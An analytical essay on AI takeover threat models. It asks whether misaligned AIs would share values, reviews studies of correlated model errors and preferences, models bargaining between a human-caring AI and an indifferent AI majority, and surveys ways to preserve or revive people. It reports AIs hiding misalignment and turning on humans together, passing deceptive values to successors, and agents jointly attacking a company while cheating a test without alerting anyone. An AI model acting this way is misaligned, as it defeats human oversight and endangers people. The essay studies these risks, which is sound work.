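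Correlation between AIs' values matters less if care for humans is common. Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough about humans at about 35%. If ten AIs each had that chance independently, there would be a 99% chance that at least one cared enough, and a correlation of 0.5 would lower it to 68%. If each AI's chance were 85%, the same correlation would lower the chance that at least one cared enough from nearly 100% to 98%.

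Correlation between AIs' values also makes large numbers of AIs less dangerous. If each AI has a 5% chance of being a destroyer, ten independent AIs have a 40% chance of including at least one, but with a correlation of 0.5 the chance is 14%. This reduces the risk from AIs that want people dead from the start, but not from AIs that would kill people for gain, since a race or a war could give all of them the same reason at once.

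### Why AIs might all turn out alike

Developers can fine-tune a trained model by training it further for a particular job. Fine-tuned versions of one model may add little more to $N$ than exact copies do. A bank's version and a hospital's version have learned different tasks, but they got most of their knowledge, and perhaps most of their values, from the same original training.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, expects advanced AIs to be closely related in this way. Training the first one will take far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains it will be able to run many copies and adapt them to new jobs. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to license a copy than to train a rival. Some will still train their own, such as a government that doesn't want its security to depend on another country's AI. But because a failed training run is expensive, they will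 probably copy the method that already worked.

Developers will then use the first AIs to help build the next ones, and this will tend to pass on the first ones' values. A deceptive AI might pass on its values deliberately. More reckless organisations will eventually be able to afford an AI like the first ones, but Hubinger expects it to be too far behind the leading AIs by then to matter.

If Hubinger is right, aligned and misaligned AIs will almost never exist side by side. The outcome then depends almost entirely on whether the first advanced AI is aligned, and people can't count on a later one to make up for its failings. Hubinger also thinks people would get little warning, because AIs that were all misaligned in the same way could wait and turn against humans together. An AI at risk of being replaced by a rival with other goals, by contrast, might act too early and reveal its misalignment.

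One critic replied that it makes no sense to call AIs alike without saying in what respect. They might all use the same learning algorithm but have very different fine-tuning data, which the critic thinks matters a good deal for alignment. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough to do every job, fine-tuning mainly determines which job it does, and he doesn't expect that to change its ultimate goals. Another reader was less sure, and thought fine-tuning could turn a model into more or less a different one. This reader also expected other organisations to train AIs from scratch, whatever the expense, once they had seen it work.

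The critic agreed that AIs would probably be similar in how well aligned they were, but for the more optimistic reason that people would work to make all of them aligned. So the two disagree mainly about why the AIs would be similar.

AIs could also be equally misaligned and still have different goals. When the critic asked why misaligned AIs would share their goals, Hubinger said that similar training would tend to produce similar substitutes for what the developers intended, because some substitutes are simpler for a model to learn than others. Whether such AIs share a goal hardly matters to the people living under them. Whether the AIs' care for people is correlated matters more, and it could be correlated even among AIs with otherwise different goals, if they all lack it for the same reason.

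Shared goals might affect whether the AIs fight. Hubinger thinks similar AIs would cooperate easily, which would make the wars that Christiano fears less likely. Hubinger's critic pointed out that humans are built very alike and still fight, and that even identical AIs could come into conflict if each wanted resources for itself.

Someone might try to give AIs varied values on purpose. A participant in another discussion observed that only a few companies train leading AIs but hundreds of millions of people use them, so AIs aligned with their users' values would vary much more than AIs aligned with their makers'. Another participant answered that present methods won't align capable, self-aware AIs with either group. Deliberate variety is also hard to rely on for protection after a takeover by misaligned AIs. Such a takeover means that training failed to give the AIs the aims their developers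 intended, so the attempt to give them different values may have failed too.

### Models from different companies make the same mistakes

No one can test the values of AIs that have taken over, but researchers have compared current language models from many developers. The largest comparisons are of the models' mistakes, because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. Agreement on a wrong answer is better evidence that they work alike.

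In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

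Part of this agreement comes from common origins. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company raised a pair's agreement by about seven percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about eight. Those effects are small compared with the 29-point gap between the average pair and random guessing, so models from different companies must also have a lot in common. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, even when they differed in company and design.

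Kim and colleagues also tested whether job applicants would get at least one interview, which closely resembles the question of whether at least one AI will help. They had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, then simulated firms that each used a model to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. If 20 firms chose independently, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would be $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. When the 20 firms used various models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, roughly the share expected with only five or six firms choosing independently.

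In the beta-binomial model, that result corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3. If care for humans were equally correlated across ten AIs, each with a 10% chance of caring, the chance that at least one cared would be 36%, instead of the 65% expected if they were independent. There is no reason to assume the correlation would be the same, though. Some applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, and good judges would all have turned them down. Still, the experiment shows that having 20 models to choose from can help much less than having 20 independent chances.

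Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked more closely at how this changes as models improve. Their measure builds on a simpler one called error consistency. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Then

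$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 82%. If two models with that accuracy are instead both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, $k$ is 0.5, halfway from independence to complete overlap. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

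Researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions, which is slight evidence against the idea that later training will make AIs more varied. Switching to a different kind of network didn't seem to be enough to restore the variety.

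These results undermine the assumption that different companies will produce independent AIs, but they don't measure how correlated the AIs' values are. A wrong answer about chemistry isn't evidence of whether a model values human life. Models may share mistakes because they learned from the same faulty web pages, or because one wrong option looks more plausible than the rest.

### Models state similar preferences

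Mazeika, Yin and colleagues came closer to measuring values in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and repeated the comparisons with the order reversed because models don't always answer consistently.

From the answers they gave every outcome $x$ an average value $\mu_x$ for each model and a spread $\sigma_x$ that reflects how much the model's answers vary. These predict how often the model will choose $x$ over another outcome $y$:

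$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two averages are equal, the model should choose each outcome half the time. The formula described larger models better than smaller ones. The largest models' preferences were circular less than 1% of the time, with one outcome preferred to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first.

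Mazeika and colleagues then compared the models' lists of values. More capable models had more similar lists, even across different families of model. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models converge because they first learn from much the same text, but didn't test this.

Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, was willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Still, a model can make such trades only if it gives each life some positive value. More capable models also tended to oppose gaining power by force more strongly, with a few exceptions. If AIs are converging on values like these, they may come to care slightly about people while also holding other values that people wouldn't like.

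Stated preferences are weak evidence of how an AI would behave. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, even the largest models chose the outcome they had rated highest only a little over 60% of the time. Later training can also change stated preferences, even if models shared their early training. The researchers trained a model to give the answers of a simulated assembly of citizens, and the change carried over to questions that weren't in the training. Developers could use such methods to make their AIs more varied or all alike.

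Two models could have very similar values overall, agreeing about parrots, elections and property rights, but disagree about whether humanity should survive. One disagreement in 500 would barely lower their measured similarity. Two models could also disagree about nearly everything else but both favor human survival.

Similarity of style is the easiest kind to overestimate. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that language models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked three of its main results. One was that models asked for a metaphor about time nearly always produce one of two kinds. When the researchers grouped the answers using several methods, the results contradicted this. The original paper had also compared answers to the same request with answers to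 unrelated requests, but any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe.

Schaeffer and colleagues still found some similarity when they used a fairer comparison, and they don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real. They also found that rewording the request reliably produced more varied answers. If similarity disappears when a request is reworded, it probably doesn't come from shared values.

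### Where models differ

The best evidence that models differ comes from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They collected requests that force a model to favour one good thing over another. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving its computing to the cloud will halve costs. The model must choose between doing the task as requested and looking after the business.

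The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values and had AIs write more than 410,000 such requests, then kept about 300,000 that were different enough from one another. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another AI scored how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values on a scale from 0 to 6. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models were split on more than 70,000 of those.

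Where the models disagreed, Anthropic's gave more weight to ethical responsibility, Google's to emotional depth and OpenAI's to efficiency. Zhang and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the text the models first learned from, their later training and their developers' written guidelines. The models also differed a lot on other values, such as business effectiveness, but not by company.

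This study looks at what models do in conversation, which is closer to conduct than a choice between A and B. But the researchers looked for requests that would divide the models, so the results don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. The choices were also between nearly all good things, such as candour and kindness. Two people who would answer such requests differently might both pull a drowning child out of a river. The models did lean the same way on some serious harms. All of them refused more often when a request carried a risk of child grooming, and in one case all five OpenAI models declined to explain how to build a gun from household items. But they weren't equally strict about the same dangers. OpenAI's models were especially likely to refuse outright when a request involved chemical risks, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus refused far more often on biological ones,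 because Anthropic had added a separate filter to it.

### What developers write down

Developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave. Zhang and colleagues focused on the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which they considered the only detailed public document of this kind at the time. Its instructions to models include assuming that users have good intentions, staying within certain bounds and having no agenda of their own. Anthropic trains models on a "constitution", a list of principles that the models use to criticise and revise their own answers. Such lists have drawn on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is directly about human welfare, and on Apple's terms of service.

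If rival developers gave their AIs different documents, the AIs might end up with different values, but a document doesn't determine what a model does. The five OpenAI models were all supposed to follow the same spec, yet they disagreed sharply on more than 26,000 requests. Three AIs that judged whether answers complied with the spec agreed only about 70% of the time, and they disagreed mostly because they interpreted its principles differently.

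In the same tests, the models' failures clustered. At least one of the five models broke the spec, or arguably did, on 23.9% of a random sample of requests. If the five had failed independently at rates that produce this figure, they would all have failed together on fewer than one in a million requests. They all failed together on 1.1%, or about one in 90. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the spec they should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

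Some of these joint failures occurred because the spec's principles can conflict so badly that no answer satisfies all of them. The five models also came from one company, so they should be more alike than models from rival companies. Even so, people relying on many AIs have most reason to fear this pattern, in which failures are usually scattered but occasionally every model fails at once.

A model that protects people because a document tells it to doesn't count as a caring AI here, because it might ignore the document once its developer no longer controlled it, just as an employee might ignore the staff handbook after leaving the company. Training on the document would help people after a takeover only if it made the model value human welfare for its own sake, and none of these tests could show whether it did.

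### From today's models to AIs in control

All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier and answered as assistants whose developers could still retrain them or switch them off. An AI that no one controlled might behave differently, either because it had hidden its aims until then or because it had never before faced a choice between human lives and its own projects.

An AI might also change its mind after long reflection. Habryka worries that this could turn its care for actual humans into care for some idealised version of them, and that worry applies whether AIs are similar or different. Two AIs with almost the same values today could reach very different conclusions, or AIs that started out different could find the same arguments convincing and converge. Extending the trend in stated preferences to AIs far more capable than the ones tested means assuming that neither their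 new powers nor their reflection will change it.

The evidence makes it unlikely that separately trained AIs have fully independent values. Models from competing companies share mistakes and stated preferences, and do so more as they improve. The evidence also suggests that their values aren't identical, since these models often respond differently from one another to requests that set one value against another. A correlation somewhere in between seems most likely, but nobody has measured it for care about humans. As the correlation in the table rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the chance that at least one of a hundred AIs cares about humans falls from 90% to 15%.

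Correlation between AIs' values doesn't by itself make each AI less likely to care about people. If shared human writing makes AIs similar, it could make them similarly kind, as Amodei's account of humanlike motivations allows. In the all-or-none case, there is a 10% chance that all ten AIs care and a 90% chance that none do. The average number of caring AIs is one, the same as if each independently had a 10% chance of caring.

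Whether people should want AIs to be alike therefore depends on how many caring AIs it takes to protect them. If one in ten is enough, people have a 65% chance of protection when the AIs are independent and a 10% chance when they are all alike. If it takes a majority, meaning at least six of the ten, the chance is only about one in 7,000 with independent AIs, 7% with a correlation of 0.5, and 10% with AIs that are all alike.

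## What a caring minority could obtain from an indifferent majority

One caring AI among ten is probably too weak to force the other nine to leave people alone. But it might be able to make a deal with them, because they are only indifferent to people and nearly all the energy and matter they want is in places where nobody lives.

### Why both sides can gain

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) illustrates such a deal with two movements racing to control the first AI with general abilities. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each has an even chance of winning, and the winner imposes its values everywhere. If victory is worth 100 to each side and defeat nothing, each side's expected value is 50.

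If they compromise instead, the welfarists remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They keep some of every species and add robots and simulated animals that can't suffer. The ecologists might find this about 60% as good as victory, so each side gets 60 for certain.

The extra ten points come from the two sides caring most about different things. If both had wanted the same iron, they could only have split it, and a deal would have helped them only by avoiding the damage of a fight.

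An AI that cares about humans and AIs that are indifferent to them have even more room for a deal than the ecologists and welfarists. Suppose an AI cares only about people's survival and would win a war against the others 1% of the time. Fighting would give people at most a 1% chance of surviving. If sparing them takes a billionth of all resources, as Greenblatt estimates, the others could give this AI everything it wants and keep the rest. On Tomasik's scale, the caring AI would go from 1 to 100, and the others would go from 99 to almost exactly 100. As Tomasik points out, compromise can benefit even a side that gives no weight to what the other wants, so the others wouldn't need to respect the caring AI's values.

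### How a fight that never happens sets the terms

Tomasik thinks each side's share in a compromise depends on its chance of winning if the two fought to the end, which depends on its resources and how fast they could grow. He admits that this amounts to "might makes right" and sees no way to avoid it, so he doesn't expect compromises to be fair.

When to settle matters because the parties' relative strength changes as they grow. Tomasik compares this decision to company founders deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later. A party can gain by waiting if it expects to become stronger, but it should settle early if it expects to become weaker. A cautious AI that cares about humans would probably become weaker relative to its rivals. If it started with a tenth of all industry and doubled it every two years while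 its rivals doubled theirs every year, it would have about a third of 1% of the total after ten years.

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why even enemies usually have a deal available. Suppose two countries are dividing $100. Either can start a war that takes $20 from each and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is then worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, let $p$ be the chance that side A wins, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be what war would cost each side as a share of what they are dividing. If neither side likes or dislikes risk, both prefer peace whenever A's share $x$ satisfies

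$$p-c_A < x < p+c_B$$

The odds of winning determine roughly where this range lies, and the costs of war determine how wide it is. Fearon's argument doesn't determine where in the range the two sides will settle, so in his example one country might get $31 or $69.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way of choosing a single point in 1950. His rule starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party ends up with if bargaining fails. The parties should then pick the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible:

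$$(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what the deal is worth to each party, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are what disagreement is worth to each. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must not choose a deal if another would make both parties better off, and it must treat parties in identical positions alike. The result must not change if the units of measurement change, or if options that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway are removed.

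To apply the rule, suppose a caring AI faces a majority that acts as one, and each side values resources in proportion to how much it gets. The caring AI would win a war with probability $w$, the war would destroy a fraction $f$ of everything, and the winner would take what was left. If bargaining fails, the caring AI can expect $w(1-f)$ and the majority $(1-w)(1-f)$. Peace saves the fraction $f$, and Nash's rule divides that saving equally. The caring AI's share is therefore

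$$x = w(1-f)+\frac{f}{2}$$

| Caring AI's chance of winning a war | Share of everything that a war would destroy | Caring AI's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14% |
| 1% | 10% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.05% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

An AI with a 1% chance of winning a war gets nearly 6% of all resources if the war would destroy a tenth of them, because the majority would bear nearly all of that loss and will give up part of its share to avoid it. Even if the chance of winning and the fraction destroyed were both 0.1%, the AI's share would be about 1.5 million times the billionth needed to spare the Earth. But an AI that could neither win a war nor do any damage gets nothing, because the others lose nothing by ignoring it. So an AI that cares about people may need only a little power to protect them, but it can't do so with none unless someone outside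 the bargain is willing to give up resources for it.

Real bargainers might not follow Nash's rule. A majority that made one final offer could push the caring AI down to the bottom of Fearon's range, which is what the caring AI could expect to get by fighting. With both numbers at 0.1%, that is still almost a million times what it needs. For an AI that can do damage but has no chance of winning, the bottom of the range is zero.

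Caring about people can also weaken an AI's bargaining position, because a war that killed many people would be worse for the caring AI than for its rivals. If it would give up 5% of all resources to prevent those deaths, its share under Nash's rule falls by half that amount, from 5.9% to 3.4%. If it would give up about 12%, its share falls to zero.

### From a share of resources to people's safety

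An AI that gets 0.15% of everything must still be willing to devote about one part in 1.5 million of that share to people. Otherwise they die, even though it could easily have saved them.

An AI needs to care far less about people to buy their safety than to fight for it. Suppose an AI owns 1% of everything and would lose a tenth of that in a war. It would fight solely to protect people only if it valued their safety at least as much as a tenth of what it owned. But it could buy their safety with one ten-millionth of what it owned if the other AIs asked only for enough to replace what they would lose by sparing people. An AI that cares slightly would still fight to keep its own possessions, and its ability to do so secures the resources it can use to buy people's safety.

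The other AIs might charge much more than they would lose by sparing people. Suppose the caring AI owns a tenth of everything, is secure, and would spend up to a thousandth of its share, or a ten-thousandth of everything, on people. If bargaining fails, each AI keeps what it has and people die. Nash's bargaining rule then sets the price halfway between the billionth of everything that the others would lose and the ten-thousandth that the caring AI would pay. That price is about 50,000 times the others' loss.

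The caring AI would still be better off giving up this much, and people would be safe. But anyone who can profit so much from agreeing to leave people unharmed has a reason to seem about to harm them, so the trade could become extortion. If any one of the nine other AIs could block the deal, each could also hold out for more. If all ten AIs split the gains equally, the caring AI would get only a tenth, and people might not survive a long dispute over the split.

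Fearon measures the losses from a war against the value of what the winner would gain, so even small losses can outweigh a prize of little value. If the Earth is worth a billionth of everything to the majority, and the majority would lose a millionth of everything in a war, it would lose a thousand times what the Earth is worth to it. The majority should therefore let the caring AI have the Earth, provided that the AI really would fight and that the Earth is all they are fighting over.

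### When the majority would rather take than trade

A war might also eliminate a rival permanently, and the majority would then gain everything the rival owned. Suppose nine AIs that each own a tenth of all resources are certain to defeat the tenth AI, and that the war would destroy 2% of everything. The nine would end up with 98% between them instead of 90%. Under Nash's rule, the tenth AI could keep only 1% by negotiating, although it started with 10%.

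How much an AI can keep depends on how its resources affect its chance of winning a war. Economists often model each side's chance as proportional to its resources raised to some power, which is higher when war favours the larger side more strongly. If a caring AI has a tenth of all industry and the majority has the rest, its chance of winning would be 10% with a power of one, about 1.2% with a power of two, and about 0.015% with a power of four.

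If war strongly favours whoever strikes first, the majority may destroy the caring AI before any bargaining starts. The majority could also leave the caring AI out of the negotiations and divide its property. But its members would have to trust one another, because once they had shown that a large group can rob a smaller one, any of them might be robbed next.

A caring AI might have an advantage if its rivals were divided. Suppose any six of the ten AIs could impose their terms on the rest. If six of them shared everything equally, each would get about 17%. But if one of the six was the caring AI, and it asked only for the Earth to be spared, the other five would each get almost 20%, so rival groups would compete to recruit it.

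Only an AI willing to give up nearly everything else for people would ally with the others in return for so little. An AI that cares about people slightly would probably want as large a share of the universe as any other AI. The other five might also break their promise once they had won, unless the caring AI kept some way to punish them for it.

### Whether the majority would keep its promise

The majority would have to keep its promise for as long as people existed, but the caring AI might hand over its side of the trade all at once. After that, the majority would gain by breaking the deal and using the Earth. It would gain very little, perhaps a billionth of its resources, so even a small penalty would deter it if the penalty were certain. Losing the chance of further trade could be enough. Tomasik points to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs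 repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or cheat. Programs did well if they never cheated first but punished those that did.

Such penalties work only if the caring AI remains worth trading with and notices when someone breaks the deal. Tomasik shows how distance could make violations hard to detect. He imagines a congress at the centre of our supercluster, which is about 110 million light years across. The most distant members would need 55 million years to send their representatives and another 55 million to receive the decisions. If the congress sent inspectors to check compliance, a member might destroy them, and the congress might never be able to prove it.

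Tomasik therefore suggests dividing the universe before anyone sends out the first probes, or keeping a mix of factions in every region so that each can restrain the others. This suggests that to protect people, a caring AI should take charge of the Earth from the start, or at least keep enough power nearby to defend it. If it moved its industry to another star system and left other AIs in control of the Earth, it would be relying on their goodwill.

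The AIs' goals might also change. Tomasik doubts that such complex minds could keep the same goals for billions of years. If their values drifted apart as they reflected and redesigned themselves, the successors of the AIs that signed a treaty might disagree about what a phrase such as "leave people unharmed" means, even if the signers had largely agreed.

Shifts in power would further strain a deal. Fearon points out that a rising side could avoid war by offering concessions now and later. But it may be unable to guarantee the later ones, like the growing neighbour in Clifton's account. A caring AI whose share of industry is shrinking should therefore insist on something the others can't easily take back, even if it has to accept less.

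### When the two sides misjudge each other

Both sides may want a deal and still fail to reach one if they disagree about who would win. In Fearon's example, two countries have $100 to divide. If each is sure of victory, each values war at $80 and rejects anything less, so no split satisfies both. He argues that rational parties would agree about the odds if they had the same information. They disagree because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to exaggerate.

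In the model with the caring AI, the two sides can agree only if the sum of their estimates of their own chances of winning, multiplied by $1-f$, is at most 1, where $f$ is the fraction of everything that war would destroy. If war would destroy a tenth, the estimates can add up to as much as 111%. If it would destroy a thousandth, they can't exceed about 100.1%. Suppose the caring AI thinks it has a 2% chance of winning and the majority thinks it has a 99% chance. They can reach a deal if war would destroy a tenth of everything, but not if it would destroy only a thousandth.

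Clifton suggests that AIs could let rivals inspect copies of them. This would help here, but it would also expose any AI that had been bluffing, and a weak AI trying to protect people may need to bluff more than its rivals do.

Tomasik notes that animals and people miss many deals that seem to be available. Two evenly matched bull seals could share a harem of 100 cows and avoid injury, but they fight. Charities for and against gun control could agree to give equal amounts to a cause they both support without either side losing ground, yet he hadn't heard of any that did. This may be because one side overestimates how effective its money is, or because donors care more about showing which side they are on than about changing the law. AIs might be better at finding such deals, but two sides won't necessarily make a deal just because both would gain from it.

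### Values that leave little room for a deal

Fearon assumes that each side would accept half of what is at stake instead of an even chance of all or nothing. Tomasik describes an agent that would prefer to gamble because it thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size, so that a brain twice as large is worth four times as much. To this agent, half the universe would be worth only a quarter as much as all of it. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

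A caring AI with values like these could be disastrous for people. Suppose it has a 1% chance of winning a war that would destroy a thousandth of everything. The majority would concede at most 1.1% to avoid fighting, but this AI values a 1% chance of nearly everything as much as a guaranteed 10%. It would therefore fight, and 99 times out of 100 it would be defeated and lose any chance of protecting people. By contrast, an AI that mainly wants existing people to survive gets most of what it wants from its first billionth of the universe, so it has little reason to gamble for more.

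Some parties won't accept compensation at all. Tomasik mentions evidence that offering people money for something they hold sacred makes them less willing to compromise on it, although they may exchange it for something else sacred. AIs that learned their motives from human writing might act the same way. A caring AI that refused to bargain over human lives might reject a deal that saved most people because it didn't save everyone. If an AI considered it a sacred duty to remove humans, no compensation would change its mind.

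Disputes are also hard to settle when the parties can't divide what they want. Fearon's example is a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne. He thinks the parties can usually get around this by paying compensation, taking turns or drawing lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems, because drawing lots would settle the matter if everyone could rely on the loser to accept the result.

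AIs that share the Earth can't each choose their own climate. This needn't prevent a deal, because a caring AI could compensate the others with resources elsewhere.

In a Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect only a narrow range of futures to be nearly as good as possible. If so, they think the most likely way to reach one is for some people to care about what is good and, under the right conditions, trade with those who don't. Trade works best when a minority badly wants something the majority cares little about. If both sides value each additional star as much as the last, every star one side gets is a loss to the other, and trade can do little except prevent a war. This limits how much of the universe a caring AI could obtain for people, though they need only one planet to survive.

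A ban on keeping humans alive would be more dangerous than a high price for doing so. The majority might impose one because, for instance, humans who had built one superintelligence could build another. A caring AI might then have to offer to guard people as well as pay for them. It would also have little to bargain with if one AI, or a bloc that acted as one, were so powerful that it needed nothing from anyone else. In the formula, both $w$ and $f$ would then be close to zero, however deeply the weaker AI cared.

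### Deals among AIs that leave humans out

Yudkowsky has argued that advanced AIs will be able to make deals with one another but not with humans. Each AI could model how another thinks and so predict whether and when it would keep its word. Humans can't do this with an AI much cleverer than they are, so they couldn't tell one that would honour an agreement from one that only seemed likely to. The AIs would therefore have no reason to make their conduct depend on human promises. Christiano has objected that this argument assumes a great deal.

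If Yudkowsky is right, people shouldn't expect to negotiate their own survival. But a caring AI would be a party to the negotiations and could ask for people's safety, as another AI might ask for a particular star. The other AIs would only have to predict the caring AI's behaviour, not that of humans. A parent can similarly sign a contract that benefits a baby who can't read it. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's concession that a good AI could obtain a share of the universe on humanity's behalf.

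The caring AI would have to be capable enough to take part in these agreements. If it had fallen far behind its rivals, it might be no better than humans at judging their promises. Rivals that understood it might also offer it less, because they could see that it would never start a war that endangered people. And they might use their ability to judge one another's promises to form an alliance against it. So even if Yudkowsky's argument is correct and AIs can reach agreements more easily, those agreements won't necessarily protect people.

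### Small groups of AI agents in practice

Experiments with language models give some evidence that a few determined agents can change what a larger group does. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last few turns but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group.

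The researchers tested four models from 2023 and 2024, usually in groups of 24. With every model, the whole group settled on one letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four. The researchers then took groups that already agreed on a letter and added agents that always picked a different one.

The share of these committed agents needed to change a group's choice varied widely. With Meta's Llama 3, 2% could be enough, or one agent in a group of 48. With the older Llama 2, it could take 67%, a majority. Groups also tended to drift towards some letters even when individual agents had no initial preference, and it took more committed agents to move a group away from a letter it favoured. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 25% of a group of people could change its convention.

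These agents had no reason to prefer one letter over another, and they gained by agreeing. AIs indifferent to people might be similarly easy to persuade if they gave up nothing by sparing people and everyone benefited from following the same rule. But they would have to give up something, even if only a billionth of their resources, and the naming game didn't test whether agents would give anything up to satisfy a minority. The agents in each group were also copies of one model, whereas the hope for a caring minority depends on AIs with different values. And if a few committed agents can establish a rule that protects people, a few others might be able to overturn it.

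*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an attack on the company Hugging Face by about 700 of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. It found one agent that stayed out of the attack entirely and none that tried to alert humans. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and the one that stayed out had nothing to offer the others in return for stopping, so the incident is very different from a negotiation in which powerful AIs decide whether humans live. Still, the agent's refusal did nothing for Hugging Face, and an AI that only refused to harm people itself would leave them just as exposed to the indifferent majority.

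## Shielding living people, storing them and reviving them

A deal among AIs can protect only people who are still alive when it takes effect or who can be revived later. If a takeover kills six billion people in its first week, and an AI that cares about humans obtains a promise of safety for them in the second, the promise covers the two billion survivors.

Records good enough for revival would let a caring AI help people even after they had been killed. Suppose ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance of caring, which gives a 65% chance that at least one does. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that a caring AI gains influence before the killing starts half the time. Shielding then works about 33% of the time. If good enough records exist in a fifth of the cases where the caring AI comes too late, revival adds six or seven percentage points.

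An AI that doesn't care about people might still scan its victims' brains because it expects the information to be useful, and a different AI might use the scans to revive the victims a thousand years later. How much the second AI could restore would depend on what the first one kept.

### From a habitable Earth to written records

Leaving the Earth habitable is the most demanding form of protection. People keep their bodies, their families and the places they live in, and nobody needs reviving. This requires no new technology, but the AIs would have to limit their waste heat and avoid blocking the planet's sunlight.

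Shelters take fewer resources, and the people in them are still the same people. But an AI trying only to preserve the species might build shelters for a few thousand people and let everyone else die. Humans have little experience living in sealed habitats. In 1991, eight volunteers began a two-year stay in Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses and living quarters in Arizona. The managers had to pump in oxygen when the level fell too low. An AI with enough industry to overheat the Earth could presumably build a more reliable habitat.

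Uploading people would take even fewer resources, but nobody can do it yet. In 2024 researchers published a map of the neurons and connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A wiring map also leaves out much of what determines how a brain behaves, such as the chemistry that makes a connection stronger or weaker.

An AI could also store brain scans without running them, or store the brains themselves. This keeps revival possible, but the people stored have no life in the meantime. Detailed scans take up a lot of storage. When researchers imaged one cubic millimetre of human brain closely enough to trace its wiring, the images filled 1.4 million gigabytes, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger. Preserving the tissue is easier. In 2018 a team won a prize for preserving a pig's brain with its connections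 apparently intact, using a chemical fixative and then deep cooling. No known method could bring such a brain back to life. Several hundred people have arranged for companies to store their bodies or heads at very low temperatures after death, but nobody knows whether their memories survive. Brain cells start to die within minutes of losing oxygen, so an AI that wanted good scans would have to work quickly after a massacre or scan people while they were alive.

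An AI that had only genomes could bring back the species but not anyone who had died. Identical twins have almost the same genome but are two people with separate memories. In 2020 scientists cloned a black-footed ferret from cells frozen in 1988, but they used domestic ferret eggs and a domestic ferret as the surrogate mother. After human extinction, an AI that had stored genomes only as data would have to make the chromosomes, find substitutes for the egg and the womb, and raise the first children without human adults.

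Written and digital records contain some of what genomes leave out, such as a person's opinions, jokes and accounts of their past. Language models can already imitate how someone writes. A later AI might use these records to imitate a person convincingly, but it would have to guess anything the records didn't include.

Whether any of this counts as survival depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On one view, the same living body, or at least the same brain, has to continue. On another, it is enough for the person's memories and character to continue in someone, whether in a brain or in some other physical system. People who mainly want humanity to survive may not mind which individuals survive.

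| What the AI keeps | Does the same body survive? | Do memories and character survive? | Does humanity survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth, or shelters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
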